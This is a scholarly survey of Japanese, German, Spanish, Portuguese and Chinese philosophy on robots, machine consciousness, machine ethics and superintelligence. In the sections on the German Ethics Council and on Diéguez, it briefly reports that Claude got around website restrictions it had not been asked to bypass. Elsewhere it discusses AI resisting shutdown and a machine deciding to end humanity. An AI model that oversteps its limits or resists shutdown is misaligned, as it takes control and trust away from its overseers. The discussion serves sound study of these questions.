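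Some historical evidence supports the claim. Odori (2022), in *ロボット・宗教・ジェンダー* ("Robots, religion, gender"), contrasts the rebellious workers of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which came out in Japanese in the 1920s, with Gakutensoku, a Japanese robot of the same decade. Its builder, the botanist Makoto Nishimura, gave it a face like a Buddha's or a high priest's. Gakutensoku did no work, but seemed to meditate until a lamp in its left hand lit up, and then wrote with its right hand as if inspired. In 2019 the Kōdaiji temple in Kyoto introduced an android of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, which preaches on the Heart Sutra. Another temple has held funerals for hundreds of Sony's Aibo robot dogs.

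People chose to report these cases because they are striking. Kureha (2022), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots"), summarises his 2021 attack on what he calls techno-animism theory, the view that animism towards machines is a special Japanese virtue. He doubts that Japanese people are particularly animistic or friendly towards robots, that such an attitude comes from tradition, and that it would be a good basis for living with robots.

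Surveys mostly support his first doubt. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. They reported in 2007 that Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests and that the Americans were the most positive. About half of the participants came from online communities of Aibo enthusiasts, so the figures do not represent whole populations. Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university in 2009. The Japanese staff had more experience of robots, but in tests of automatic associations, both groups more readily linked pleasant words with people and weapons with robots.

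A 2023 survey by the polling company Ipsos is evidence to the contrary. Only 23 per cent of its Japanese respondents said that products using AI made them nervous, the lowest share among 31 countries. However, the question was about AI products in general, and people can be calm about something because they rarely think about it.

Japan's use of factory robots has a more ordinary explanation than belief in spirits. Companies were short of workers in the 1960s and 1970s, and large firms that promised lifelong employment could move people to other jobs when they installed robots, so workers had less to fear from the machines.

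Animism would not guarantee friendly relations between people and objects. In a medieval Japanese tale, old tools thrown out during the year-end cleaning turn into demons and take revenge on their former owners. They later repent and attain Buddhahood.

The philosopher Yūko Takahashi objects to techno-animism theory on other grounds, arguing that its supporters confuse what is the case with what ought to be. Even if every Japanese person saw a soul in robots, it would not follow that they should, or that engineers should encourage them to. Takahashi and Kureha disagree about method, including what it means for work in ethics to be "evidence-based". Kureha also warns that the theory could harm society. For example, care home staff who assume that residents will welcome a robot because the residents are Japanese have less reason to ask them.

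## German debates on artificial subjects and machine ethics, 2001 to 2026

While most of the Japanese philosophers asked how people should live with robots, Thomas Metzinger, who taught at the University of Mainz, asked whether people should build robots with an inner life at all. In *Auf der Suche nach einem neuen Bild des Menschen* (2000) ("In search of a new image of the human being"), he warned that research on artificial life might set off a second evolution that national governments could hardly steer. In 2001 he published "Postbiotisches Bewusstsein" ("Postbiotic Consciousness"), whose subtitle means "How to build an artificial subject, and why we should not do it", in a book that accompanied an exhibition at a computer museum in Paderborn.

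### How to build a subject

Gotthard Günther had argued that no machine could have a self, and Metzinger thinks that people don't have one either. In *Die Selbstmodell-Theorie der Subjektivität* ("The self-model theory of subjectivity"), he argues that there is only the experience of being someone, which arises when a brain maintains a model of the organism it belongs to.

Metzinger's example is a patient called Philip, who had lost his left arm and for years had felt a paralysed phantom in its place. The neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran had him hold his right hand beside a mirror, so that he seemed to see two hands, and try to move both. Philip cried out that his left arm was connected again. When he closed his eyes, the phantom stopped moving. Philip had no left arm, so Metzinger concludes that what moved was Philip's self-model.

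Philip experienced a model of an arm as an actual arm. Metzinger calls a model "transparent" when the system using it cannot recognise it as a model, much as people look through a clean window without noticing the glass. Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, summarises the recipe for an artificial subject from his later book *The Ego Tunnel* (2009). A world appears to a system once its builder gives it an integrated model of the world, assigns events to a present moment and makes the model transparent. If the builder adds an equally transparent model of the system itself, it seems to the system that it is someone.

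Metzinger's recipe may be incomplete. A robot vacuum cleaner has a map of the room and a marker for its current position, and it cannot recognise either as a representation, yet few people believe that a world appears to it. Metzinger could answer that its model is too crude, but he would then have to say how rich a model must be.

### From possible suffering to abstaining

In a 2020 podcast with the technology researcher Karsten Wendland, Metzinger named four conditions that a machine would have to meet in order to suffer:

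1. It is conscious.
2. It has a sense of being someone.
3. It represents some of its own states as bad, for example hardware damage that it does not yet understand.
4. Its self-model is transparent, so it cannot distance itself from those states.

He considers each condition necessary but does not claim the four together are enough. If he is right, engineers can rule out suffering by making sure at least one of them is missing. A machine that felt no concern for its own existence, for example, might be conscious without suffering.

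The case against building conscious machines also rests on the fact that their makers would not yet know how to build them well. In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger compared the first such machines to infants whom scientists had deliberately bred with severe cognitive disabilities, and who had no lobby or ethics committee to represent them. Because machines can be copied, one mistake could cause suffering on a scale that evolution never reached, whereas a machine that is never built is not deprived of anything.

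That last premise would also count against having children. Metzinger may accept this, since Wendland describes him as a negative utilitarian, someone who prioritizes reducing suffering. Other readers can accept a narrower argument. Parents know roughly what a human life is like and how to comfort a child, whereas the builders of a conscious machine would not know whether its existence was bearable or how to make it so. This argument resembles Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad prognosis, and it raises the same question of how much useful work people should give up because of a danger they cannot estimate.

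### The moratorium of 2021

Metzinger turned his appeal to researchers into a political demand after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020. He told Wendland that a majority of the group had deleted every passage on artificial consciousness from its ethics guidelines, mostly at industry's urging. When he objected to research that might create suffering, another member replied that people punish animals to make them learn faster, and said he would be interested in doing the same to machines. In *What If They Need To Suffer?* (2015), written in English, Metzinger had already argued that human thinking is so efficient because people suffer so much, and had asked whether machine intelligence would need suffering too.

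Metzinger's *Artificial suffering* (2021), written in English, calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or "knowingly risks" it. It also proposes a research programme to refine the ban as evidence comes in. The 2001 paper had neither a date nor a procedure. Metzinger did not expect conscious machines soon, but he recalled that the experts who achieved nuclear fission had said six months earlier that it was years away or impossible.

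The second half of the ban is hard to apply because, as Metzinger admits, nobody has a theory of what consciousness in a machine would be. It might cover every large language model if read strictly, but it covers very little if read leniently, since developers can say they did not know of any risk.

Metzinger thinks that consciousness leaves measurable traces. In people, for example, flexible behaviour depends on being conscious, so a sleepwalker can walk down a corridor but reacts rigidly and bumps into things. Today's language models respond flexibly to context. Either they are conscious or machines, unlike people, can respond flexibly without being conscious, and testing for flexible behaviour does not show which. Metzinger had also proposed treating a machine as conscious once it joined the debate about consciousness with a theory of its own. Language models can now do this, but they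 were trained on what people wrote about the subject.

### What English readers took up

The 2001 paper does not appear to have an English translation, but Metzinger restated its argument in English in *Being No One* and *The Ego Tunnel*. He also worked with German-speaking members of the effective altruism movement. In 2015 he, David Althaus, Lukas Gloor and others published a German discussion paper on the opportunities and risks of AI. In 2016 Althaus and Gloor published an influential English essay on "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

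Writers on AI welfare took up ideas from Metzinger's 2021 paper. *The problem of artificial suffering*, a summary for effective altruists, adopts his idea of an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a rapid spread of bad experiences through conscious machines, and connects it to s-risks and to computer copies of human brains. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, published a long interview with him in 2022. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the British philosopher Jonathan Birch discussed the moratorium the paper proposed and argued that regulation should run ahead of the technology.

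English-language researchers have clearly taken up this German philosopher's argument, though they cite his English work. They have used it mainly to discuss people's obligations to machines, and much less to examine the harm machines might do.

### A kind machine that ends humanity

Metzinger (2017) considers the danger of what he calls "benevolent artificial anti-natalism" in a German essay. He imagines a superintelligence that surpasses people in knowledge and moral reasoning. He stipulates that it is altruistic and fully respects the values people gave it, so there is no alignment problem. The machine studies human life and concludes that people suffer more than they realize, because an evolved craving to exist hides their suffering from them. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that the kindest course is for humanity to come to a peaceful end.

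The British philosopher R. N. Smart had made a similar point in English in 1958, objecting that a ruler whose only aim was to minimise suffering ought to destroy humanity painlessly. Metzinger's version adds the machine's moral authority. Like Lem's ministers, people who have accepted that the machine reasons better than they do about right and wrong have no grounds for overruling it.

The story's stipulation fails because most people value staying alive as well as avoiding suffering, and a machine that treats one of these values as wisdom and the other as a bias does not fully respect both. The story therefore does describe an alignment problem, about which of people's conflicting values an AI may correct on their behalf. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition has the same problem, because an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more might conclude that they would want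 not to exist. An English version of Metzinger's essay came out in 2017, but alignment researchers seem to have made little use of it.

### Fuchs on the living body

Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher in Heidelberg, believes that a computer could never meet the first of Metzinger's conditions. He set out his argument in *Verteidigung des Menschen* ("In Defence of the Human Being", 2020). It runs roughly as follows:

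1. All experience rests on a feeling of being alive, which arises from the constant exchange between the brain and the rest of the body.
2. An organism has such feelings because it must keep itself going, so things can go well or badly for it.
3. A computer that simulates this exchange does not carry it out, just as simulated rain makes nobody wet.
4. A computer program therefore experiences nothing, however intelligent it seems.

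Hunger, tiredness and fear support the first premise, and Metzinger thinks that signals such as those from the organ of balance anchor the human self-model. But he also told Wendland that experienced meditators report being conscious without any sense of their bodies, of time or of thought. Fuchs could reply that the meditators' bodies still regulate themselves without their noticing. In that case, the premise describes what causes experience in animals, and we can infer less from it about what might cause experience in anything else.

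Whether the third premise holds depends on the example. Simulated rain is not wet, but simulated addition produces a real sum. The dispute is over whether experience is more like rain or more like addition. Searle had used the rainstorm example in English in 1980, and people have argued about it ever since.

The second premise, which Fuchs shares with Jonas, is the strongest because it explains why anything matters to anyone. Jung, in *Sinn und Organismus* ("Meaning and Organism"), likewise reserves meaning, joy and suffering for living things. Metzinger regards being alive as a mere "hardware criterion" and, following Hilary Putnam, compares requiring it to denying people rights because of their skin colour. The comparison is unfair to Fuchs, who gives a reason why life matters to feeling. But his reason, like Jonas's, does not rule out feeling in an artefact that has to maintain itself.

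Doubts about present computers are easily confused with doubts about all machines. *In der heutigen KI ist kein Geist* ("There is no mind in today's AI"; Wendland, Lahn and Vetter 2021) quotes the engineer Ralf Otte, who grants that today's AI can think but denies that it has a mind. He still hopes that people could build a mind with different hardware, using a speculative theory that describes mind with wave functions.

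Fuchs's premises all concern mind, and none of them limits what a machine can do. He also denies that programs have goals of their own, since nothing matters to them. Bostrom's argument still works if one replaces "the machine wants X" with "the machine selects actions that bring about X". Fuchs does raise one real danger, that people who see themselves as computers, and chatbots as persons, will hand over decisions too readily. This could happen whether or not he is right about consciousness. Oxford University Press published the book in English in 2021, a year after the original.

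### Nida-Rümelin on acting for reasons

The Munich philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a former German minister of state for culture, bases his argument on reasoning rather than the body. In *Digitaler Humanismus* ("Digital Humanism", 2018), which he wrote with Nathalie Weidenfeld, he argues that people weigh reasons and that no algorithm can do this for them.

Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house and then learns that her mother is ill. To work out what she ought to do, she has to judge which reason is stronger. She can get this wrong, so the strength of a reason is not just a matter of how she feels. Nida-Rümelin concludes that a description of her brain processes would leave out what she ought to do.

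Nida-Rümelin also argues from mathematics that human reasoning is not an algorithm. He draws on results like the one Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936, that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in a basic system of logic, whether the statement is logically valid. The argument works only if people can do what the algorithm cannot, and nobody has shown that they can. An algorithm can find a proof of any valid statement in this system if it searches long enough. It may search forever only when the statement is not valid, and people get stuck on such statements too. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem has the same gap.

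The argument from reasons is better. If a program correctly predicts that the woman will visit her mother, the prediction gives her no reason to go, and she still has to decide. This shows that predicting a decision is different from making it, but it doesn't distinguish people from machines. A machine that weighed considerations would still have to weigh them, even if someone had forecast its output.

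These premises are also about mind. A system that only imitates weighing reasons can still outplan the people who try to stop it. Nida-Rümelin's practical conclusion, that people remain responsible for whatever their machines do, is more relevant to danger because it gives companies a motive to be careful. As with Vieira Pinto, however, people can be responsible for a machine without being able to control it. The book has been available in English since 2022.

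### Misselhorn on machines that decide to kill

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at Göttingen, has less demanding criteria for moral agency. In *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* ("Basic Questions of Machine Ethics", 2018), she treats agency as a matter of degree with two dimensions. The first is that a system's behaviour originates in the system, meaning it responds flexibly to its surroundings without someone directing each step. The second is that it acts for reasons, which requires internal states that function like beliefs and desires. It becomes a moral agent when moral considerations are among its reasons.

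A care robot could meet these conditions. If an old man refuses his tablets, the robot has to weigh his health against his right to decide, and perhaps choose whether to call his daughter. It can do this without being conscious. Misselhorn holds that it would still not be responsible, because it lacks consciousness, free will and the ability to reflect on its own values. She therefore wants people to keep substantial responsibility, and machines to support human autonomy and never decide about human life and death.

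Her main reason for the last rule comes from war. She argues that morality may permit a soldier to kill an enemy but never obliges him to. He can always spare the particular person in front of him, even when killing would be legitimate. A machine built to fire whenever certain conditions are met removes that choice and in effect turns the permission into a duty.

Programmers could make the machine spare one target in ten at random. This would give each target a chance of survival, but nobody would have decided to show them mercy. A more serious objection is that artillery crews fire at people they never see, so they do not decide about individuals either. Misselhorn must either condemn much of modern warfare or explain why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon is worse than one who orders a bombardment.

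Misselhorn's argument does not depend on machines making mistakes. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in English in 2009 that robots might obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers. If he is right, her rule could lead to more deaths, and she would still have to defend it. Her argument does assume that the machine follows fixed conditions. A weapon controlled by a language model might refuse to fire, and then she would have to rely on her demand that people bear the responsibility.

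Unlike Fuchs and Nida-Rümelin, Misselhorn reaches a conclusion about what people may let machines do, and it holds whether or not machines have minds. It covers machines that people deliberately authorise to kill, but not machines that escape their control. She has also published her views in English. The closest English-language counterpart is a 2012 paper by the American philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued that the decision to kill requires human judgement.

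### The German Ethics Council

The German Ethics Council, which advises the parliament and government, published its opinion *Mensch und Maschine* ("Humans and Machines") in March 2023, when Nida-Rümelin was a deputy chair. The Council holds, much as he does, that acting in the full sense requires intentions and reasons. It concludes that only people can bear responsibility, because it believes machines have neither intentions nor reasons.

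The opinion covers medicine, schools, public debate and public administration. In each field, the Council asks whether delegating a task to a machine expands or reduces people's ability to direct their own lives. A tool that detects tumours may improve a doctor's abilities, but it may also weaken them if she stops exercising her own judgement.

The Council warns that a system meant to support decisions can end up making them. Suppose a social worker uses software that estimates how much danger a child is in. Officially she makes the decision, but she has forty other cases, and if she departs from the score and something goes wrong, she will have to explain why she did so. She may come to approve whatever the software recommends.

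The Council discusses losing control in this sense, along with dependence on digital infrastructure and systems too opaque to check. It does not examine human extinction or AI that resists correction. Its opinion came out two days before an open letter in English called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly because of such fears.

The omission follows from the Council's view that only people act, which means that loss of control has to consist in people delegating too much. But nobody had delegated to Claude the task of getting around restrictions on websites. The Council's account fits gradual disempowerment much better, and it came out almost two years before Kulveit and colleagues' paper on the subject. Kulveit and colleagues also explain why competition would keep pushing institutions to delegate even when everyone can see the harm.

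### German work of 2025

Recent German books about language models are mostly about people. In *Sprachmaschinen* ("Language Machines", 2025), the media scholar Roberto Simanowski asks what people lose when they leave writing, and some of their thinking, to AI, and whose values the models spread. The second question adds a political side to alignment, because a company that succeeds in giving its model good values also passes its own idea of what is good to everyone who uses the model.

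The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff attacks talk of superintelligence in *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* ("Artificial Intelligence and the New Fascism", 2025). He regards it as part of an ideology that serves technology companies and the far right, and sees the real danger in governments that use AI to sort people and concentrate power. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a related argument in English in 2024. The danger Mühlhoff describes is real, because governments can do great harm with AI that works exactly as they intend. But a warning can be true even if powerful people benefit from it, and a government that concentrates power in AI systems would have more to lose if it could not control them.

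Metzinger has continued to write in English. Metzinger (2025) discusses the concern that conscious machines could raise ethical problems at least as large as those people already face over animals. Some of these problems could be harder, since people partly know how to read a suffering animal's body and behaviour.

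## Spanish and Portuguese debates on artificial agents, 2007 to 2026

Misselhorn set out what a machine would need to act for moral reasons. About a decade earlier, Luís Moniz Pereira, a computer scientist at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, had begun writing programs that do a simple version of this. He and the Indonesian computer scientist Ari Saptawijaya used logic programs, which consist of rules under which one thing is true if certain others are.

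### A program that compares its options

In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007), Pereira and Saptawijaya programmed six versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, Ian stands on a footbridge beside a heavy man and could stop the trolley by shoving him onto the track. Pereira and Saptawijaya also put a heavy rock within Ian's reach.

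The program derives the consequences of each option. It discards any option that uses someone's death to stop the trolley, then picks the remaining one with the fewest deaths.

| Option | Deaths | Is a death the means? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 5 | No | Permitted, but worse |
| Shove the man | 1 | Yes | Ruled out |
| Shove the rock | 0 | No | Chosen |

Without the rock, the program lets five people die. In another version, the program saves the five by diverting the trolley onto a side track where a man is standing, since his death is not what saves them. Both verdicts follow the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. It permits a harm that is a side effect of achieving a greater good, but forbids a harm that is the means to it.

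The program could not tell means from side effects, because Pereira and Saptawijaya had labelled each death by hand. They later found a way to derive the labels. The program of Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, cancels the harm and checks whether the goal still comes about. They tried it on two air raids that kill the same number of civilians and end a war:

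1. In the terror raid, the deaths terrify the enemy, and the terror ends the war. If the program cancels the deaths, there is no terror and the war continues. The deaths were a means, so the doctrine forbids the raid.
2. In the tactical raid, the bombs destroy a military target, which ends the war, and also kill civilians nearby. If the program cancels the deaths, the war still ends. They were a side effect, so the doctrine permits the raid.

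The answer depends on how the programmer describes the events. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out in the early 1980s that a terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. A programmer could write that the bombs make people look dead and that this appearance terrifies the enemy. Cancelling the deaths would then leave the terror in place, and the program would permit the terror raid.

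People's judgements are also a less settled standard than the first program implied. It forbade diverting the trolley in the "loop" case, where this saves the five only if the trolley hits a man on the side track. But 56 per cent of respondents in a survey cited in the later paper thought the diversion permissible. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore also modelled a more lenient doctrine, which allows the diversion if the man was already on the track but not if someone has to push him there.

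In 2024 the alignment researcher Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a related test for what an AI system intends. The test is whether the system would act the same way if the outcome were going to happen anyway. It suits systems that learn, because nobody has to write out the rules they follow.

### Why an apology has to cost something

Pereira also simulated how cooperation evolves when agents play games repeatedly and copy the most successful strategies. Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021), in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, report that agents with some ability to recognise intentions prevail over agents without it. These agents also raise the overall level of cooperation, even when recognising intentions carries a penalty.

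Agents can instead agree in advance to cooperate and set a penalty for cheating. But free-riders join only when another agent gives up some of its payoff to arrange the agreement. Han, Santos and colleagues (2015) found in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* that recognising intentions can overcome this weakness.

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) models 100 agents who sometimes fail by accident to cooperate after agreeing to do so. When agents cannot apologize, the most successful ones take revenge by refusing to cooperate for the rest of the game. If apologies are allowed, an agent that defects can compensate its partner, and the agreement continues.

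Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that apology works best when an agent loses more by apologising than by cooperating, but less than the penalty for breaking the agreement. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and 4 by breaking the agreement. If it loses only 0.5 by apologising, it gains 0.5 each time it cheats on purpose and apologises, so cheats take over. If it loses 2 by apologising, cheating leaves it 1 point worse off each time, but an honest agent that breaks a valuable agreement by mistake can still save it. A later simulation, *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, also found that free-riders take over when agents lose too little by apologising.

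Simple strategies with fixed payoffs are poor evidence about people or language models, but they do suggest why a chatbot's apology is worth little, since the chatbot loses nothing by apologising. Users would have a better reason to trust it if the company paid them for the chatbot's errors.

### Technopersons

Pereira's agents are separate from the people they deal with, but the Spanish philosophers Javier Echeverría and Lola Almendros were more interested in agents made partly out of people. In the 1990s Echeverría had described digital networks as a "third environment", after nature and the city. He called the companies that control this environment "lords of the air", because its inhabitants depend on them much as peasants depended on feudal lords. In *Tecnopersonas* (2020), he and Almendros argued that people in the third environment become technopersons, whose identities consist partly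 of data that companies hold and process.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because her data resemble those of people who failed to repay. The bank has judged her technoperson, but the woman herself cannot buy a house. She may not know what the data contain, and she cannot easily live without them. AI agents add to the problem, because software that can use her accounts may sign, buy and write in her name while she is asleep.

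Much of this idea was already available in English. In the early 1990s the Australian researcher Roger Clarke described the "digital persona", a model of a person that others build from data and use in the person's place. He also discussed software that acts on the person's behalf. Echeverría and Almendros add an account of who rules the environment where such personas exist. Their book does not appear to have an English translation.

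### Are language models agents?

Almendros then wrote about AI in English with Xabier Barandiaran, a philosopher at the University of the Basque Country. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply three conditions for autonomous agency that Barandiaran and two colleagues had proposed in 2009:

1. **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings.
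2. **Normativity:** things can go well or badly for the system by standards of its own, which arise from what it needs in order to continue.
3. **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its behaviour, and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings to meet those standards.

The first condition comes from the concept of autopoiesis. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. When a nurse moves a hospital patient, the patient is not acting, even if the move does him good, because the nurse is the source of the movement.

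Barandiaran and Almendros hold that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. The models fail the first because people build and maintain them, and the second because their standards come from outside, through the measure of error that developers use to train them. On the third, they produce output only when prompted and keep no memory of their own between outputs. This failure is only partial because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input, and engineers can give it notes, plans and tools. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs.

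By December 2026, AI agents were working on much longer tasks. The evaluation group METR reported in November that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a success rate of about 50%. This does not affect the first condition, because an agent that works all day still runs on servers that people maintain.

The third condition is different. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that work in a loop that begins with planning how to make progress on the task, so a single instruction can set off hours of work. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them, and that errors would therefore accumulate. Errors do accumulate if nothing corrects them. An agent that succeeds at each step 98 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task only 13 per cent of the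 time. Agents that finish long tasks must therefore be far more accurate than that or repair their own mistakes. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, agents remain weaker at long-term planning because nothing shows whether a plan was the best one and early errors affect every later step.

Normativity is the hardest condition to judge. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, captures an important aspect of normativity because evaluation becomes part of how the system interacts with its environment. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that people still choose the rewards. The standards do come from people, but the trained system keeps favouring some results over others when nobody is rewarding it. Vieira Pinto's account had the same gap between where a purpose comes from and who controls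 it.

Language models in 2026 therefore still lack autonomous agency as Barandiaran and Almendros define it, but they have agency in the plainer sense of pursuing ends by choosing among actions. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that models with the right extensions may already deserve to be called autonomous agents, if the term means only a system that performs a series of tasks well. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise distinguishes working for a long time from agency in a stronger sense.

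The three measures in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) are more useful for judging danger: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it keeps pursuing a goal. A system could score highly on all three without sustaining itself, much as the hero of *Memento* kills someone even though he cannot remember what he did a few minutes earlier.

Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of autonomy may be a safety feature, because an agent that creates its own norms is "open to revolt". Revolt is only one way of losing control, however. By Bostrom's argument, a system could also resist shutdown to achieve a goal that people gave it.

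They are more persuasive about power. They argue that language models remove people, and with them the human capacity to disobey, from the sources of power. Gradual disempowerment rests on the same idea that power would depend less on people. Governments, for example, would depend less on clerks and police officers who can refuse an order.

### Cortina and the people who were not asked

Adela Cortina, a moral philosopher at the University of Valencia, wants the discussion to focus on what people do with AI. In a 2019 essay, "Ética de la inteligencia artificial", she distinguished superintelligence, human-like general intelligence, and special intelligence for particular tasks, and thought that only the last existed. She also denied that machines have autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to give oneself laws that everyone could follow, and concluded that people must remain responsible for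 decisions.

In her 2024 book *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* ("Ethics or ideology of artificial intelligence?"), Adela Cortina treats much of the talk about superintelligence and transhumanism as ideology that presents particular interests as the future of humanity. Cortina works in the tradition of discourse ethics, according to which a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and equal discussion. On this view, a city that lets an algorithm allocate housing must be able to justify the rule to a family that gets none, and it can't do so just by saying that the computer decided.

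Cortina's claim that only special intelligence exists is now hard to defend, since a single model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. But the strongest reply to her comes from her own discourse ethics. A company that builds an AI it may be unable to control puts everyone at risk and has consulted hardly any of them. The AI could take decisions away from people without having Kantian autonomy, and discussion afterwards would come too late. Cortina's ethics presupposes that people stay in control, so she has reason to object to anyone who risks losing that control, even if she thinks superintelligence unlikely.

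### Diéguez on transhumanism

In *Transhumanismo* (2017), Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at the University of Málaga, examines transhumanism's promises to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. He takes the promises one at a time and draws on Ortega to ask what kind of life the improvements are for, rather than objecting that human nature is sacred.

One promise is that people could escape death by copying their minds into computers. Suppose a scanner copies a man's mind perfectly and leaves him unharmed. The copy remembers his childhood, but there are now two of them, and he is unlikely to agree to die because the copy will live on. If the copy is not him in this case, it is hard to see why it would be him if the scanner had killed him.

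Diéguez is also sceptical of the "singularity", a common name for the runaway machine self-improvement that Good described, because past growth in computing power doesn't guarantee future growth. In a 2023 chapter written in English, he and Pablo García-Barranquero nevertheless called for governance that keeps critical decisions out of the hands of automated systems and their creators.

Those who fear loss of control can accept all of this and still think Diéguez has chosen an easy target. An AI can get round the limits people set for it without mind uploading or a singularity. Claude did so in 2026, with minor results. A more capable system could do the same where it matters more, and hide it better. Doubt about how fast AI will improve is also a poor reason to wait, because governments need time to build the institutions Diéguez asks for.

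### Corrêa's 200 guidelines

The Brazilian philosopher Nicholas Kluge Corrêa, who studied in Porto Alegre and has worked in Bonn, does the work closest to alignment research among these writers. In 2023 he and his colleagues published a review of 200 AI guidelines and recommendations from governments, companies, universities and other organisations in 37 countries. The documents were in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish, so texts in Chinese or Japanese could be included only in translation. About two-thirds of the documents came from North America and Western Europe.

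The reviewers found 17 recurring principles. The most common were:

| Principle | Documents out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 165 |
| Reliability and safety | 156 |
| Fairness | 151 |
| Privacy | 145 |
| Accountability | 139 |

These figures show which words organisations agree on. A company may use "safety" to mean that its software seldom crashes, so the 156 documents do not necessarily warn about loss of control. The figures also do not show whether anyone follows the guidelines. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the review alongside older research on whether corporate codes of ethics change behaviour.

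Corrêa's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Normativity* (2024), proposes necessary conditions for aligning an AI with human values, and sufficient conditions, which serve as a training plan. He argues that any training process that does not meet both sets will fail. This claim is too strong, because a process that lacks a sufficient condition might succeed in another way. Corrêa also tested his methods on language models, and he has helped build open models for Portuguese, which the largest developers serve less well than English.

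### Choosing a language

Pereira, Corrêa, Barandiaran and Almendros published the work described here in English. Pereira's Portuguese essay *Cibercultura, Simbiose e Sincretismo* is a version of an article that had already appeared in an English-language journal in March 2017. Publishing in English brought him readers among specialists. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) lists at least seven of his publications, and Scopus counts 27 citations of his book chapter *Modeling morality with prospective logic*.

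Cortina and Diéguez wrote their main books on these subjects in Spanish. Cortina has a large audience in Spain and Latin America. Her book on hostility to the poor, *Aporophobia*, came out in English in 2022, but her book on AI does not appear to have been translated into English.

Quaresma (2018) published *Inteligências artificiais e os limites da computação* ("Artificial intelligences and the limits of computing") in Portuguese in a Mexican journal. He argues that computers would do nothing without people to give them purposes, because they would have no motives. That may be true of a world without people, but in practice people do run computers. Only the abstract is available in English, and its translation is so literal that it is hard to follow.

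Almendros's work allows the most direct comparison, because she wrote about technology and agency in both Spanish and English. Researchers writing in English have already adopted the conclusion of her English paper, as *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) does in a study of how people converse with language models. Similar use of *Tecnopersonas* in English is hard to find. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the English paper is free online and came out when many researchers wanted to know what ChatGPT was.

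Even when these authors wrote in English, few alignment researchers read them. Pereira's readers mostly work on machine ethics, while Barandiaran and Almendros's readers mostly work on embodied theories of mind. Both fields publish in English, but they have their own journals and conferences, and alignment researchers seldom cite work from either field.

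## Chinese philosophers on superintelligence, 2016 to 2026

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang (Zhao is his family name) works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. He published his main essay on superintelligence in Chinese in April 2018, and English readers could study it about two months later. Ding explains in *The Bostrom of China?* (2018) that the essay starts with four near-term worries: self-driving cars, unemployment, weapons, and machines that estrange people from one another. It then treats superintelligence as a threat to human existence.

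Chinese interest in the subject grew after March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. The 2016 article *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'strong AI' will change the world") argued that existing machines could get out of control only in the way aircraft or dams can, and that the real danger was a few people using the technology to damage everyone else's freedom. Zhao also thought that existing AI had no will of its own, but he asked what would have to change for it to acquire one.

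### A machine that rewrites its own rules

Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, argues that the danger will come from a machine's self-consciousness and not from its abilities. He gives self-consciousness a precise meaning, which Qin (2022) quotes in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The mind of artificial intelligence and its limits"). A self-conscious being has two powers:

1. It can express anything at all, so that everything in the world can become an object of its thought.
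2. It can make its own thinking an object of thought, and so examine the rules it thinks by and find their limits.

A program that allocates hospital beds by fixed rules would have the second power in Zhao's definition if it could ask what the rules are for, notice that they leave some patients out, and write better ones. It could do this without feeling anything, so the definition concerns agency more than experience.

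Zhao uses Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to distinguish today's machines from dangerous ones. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary device that follows a finite table of rules, and an ordinary computer can calculate only what such a device could. Zhou writes in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, that Zhao thinks machines of this kind cannot deal with infinity or with questions about themselves.

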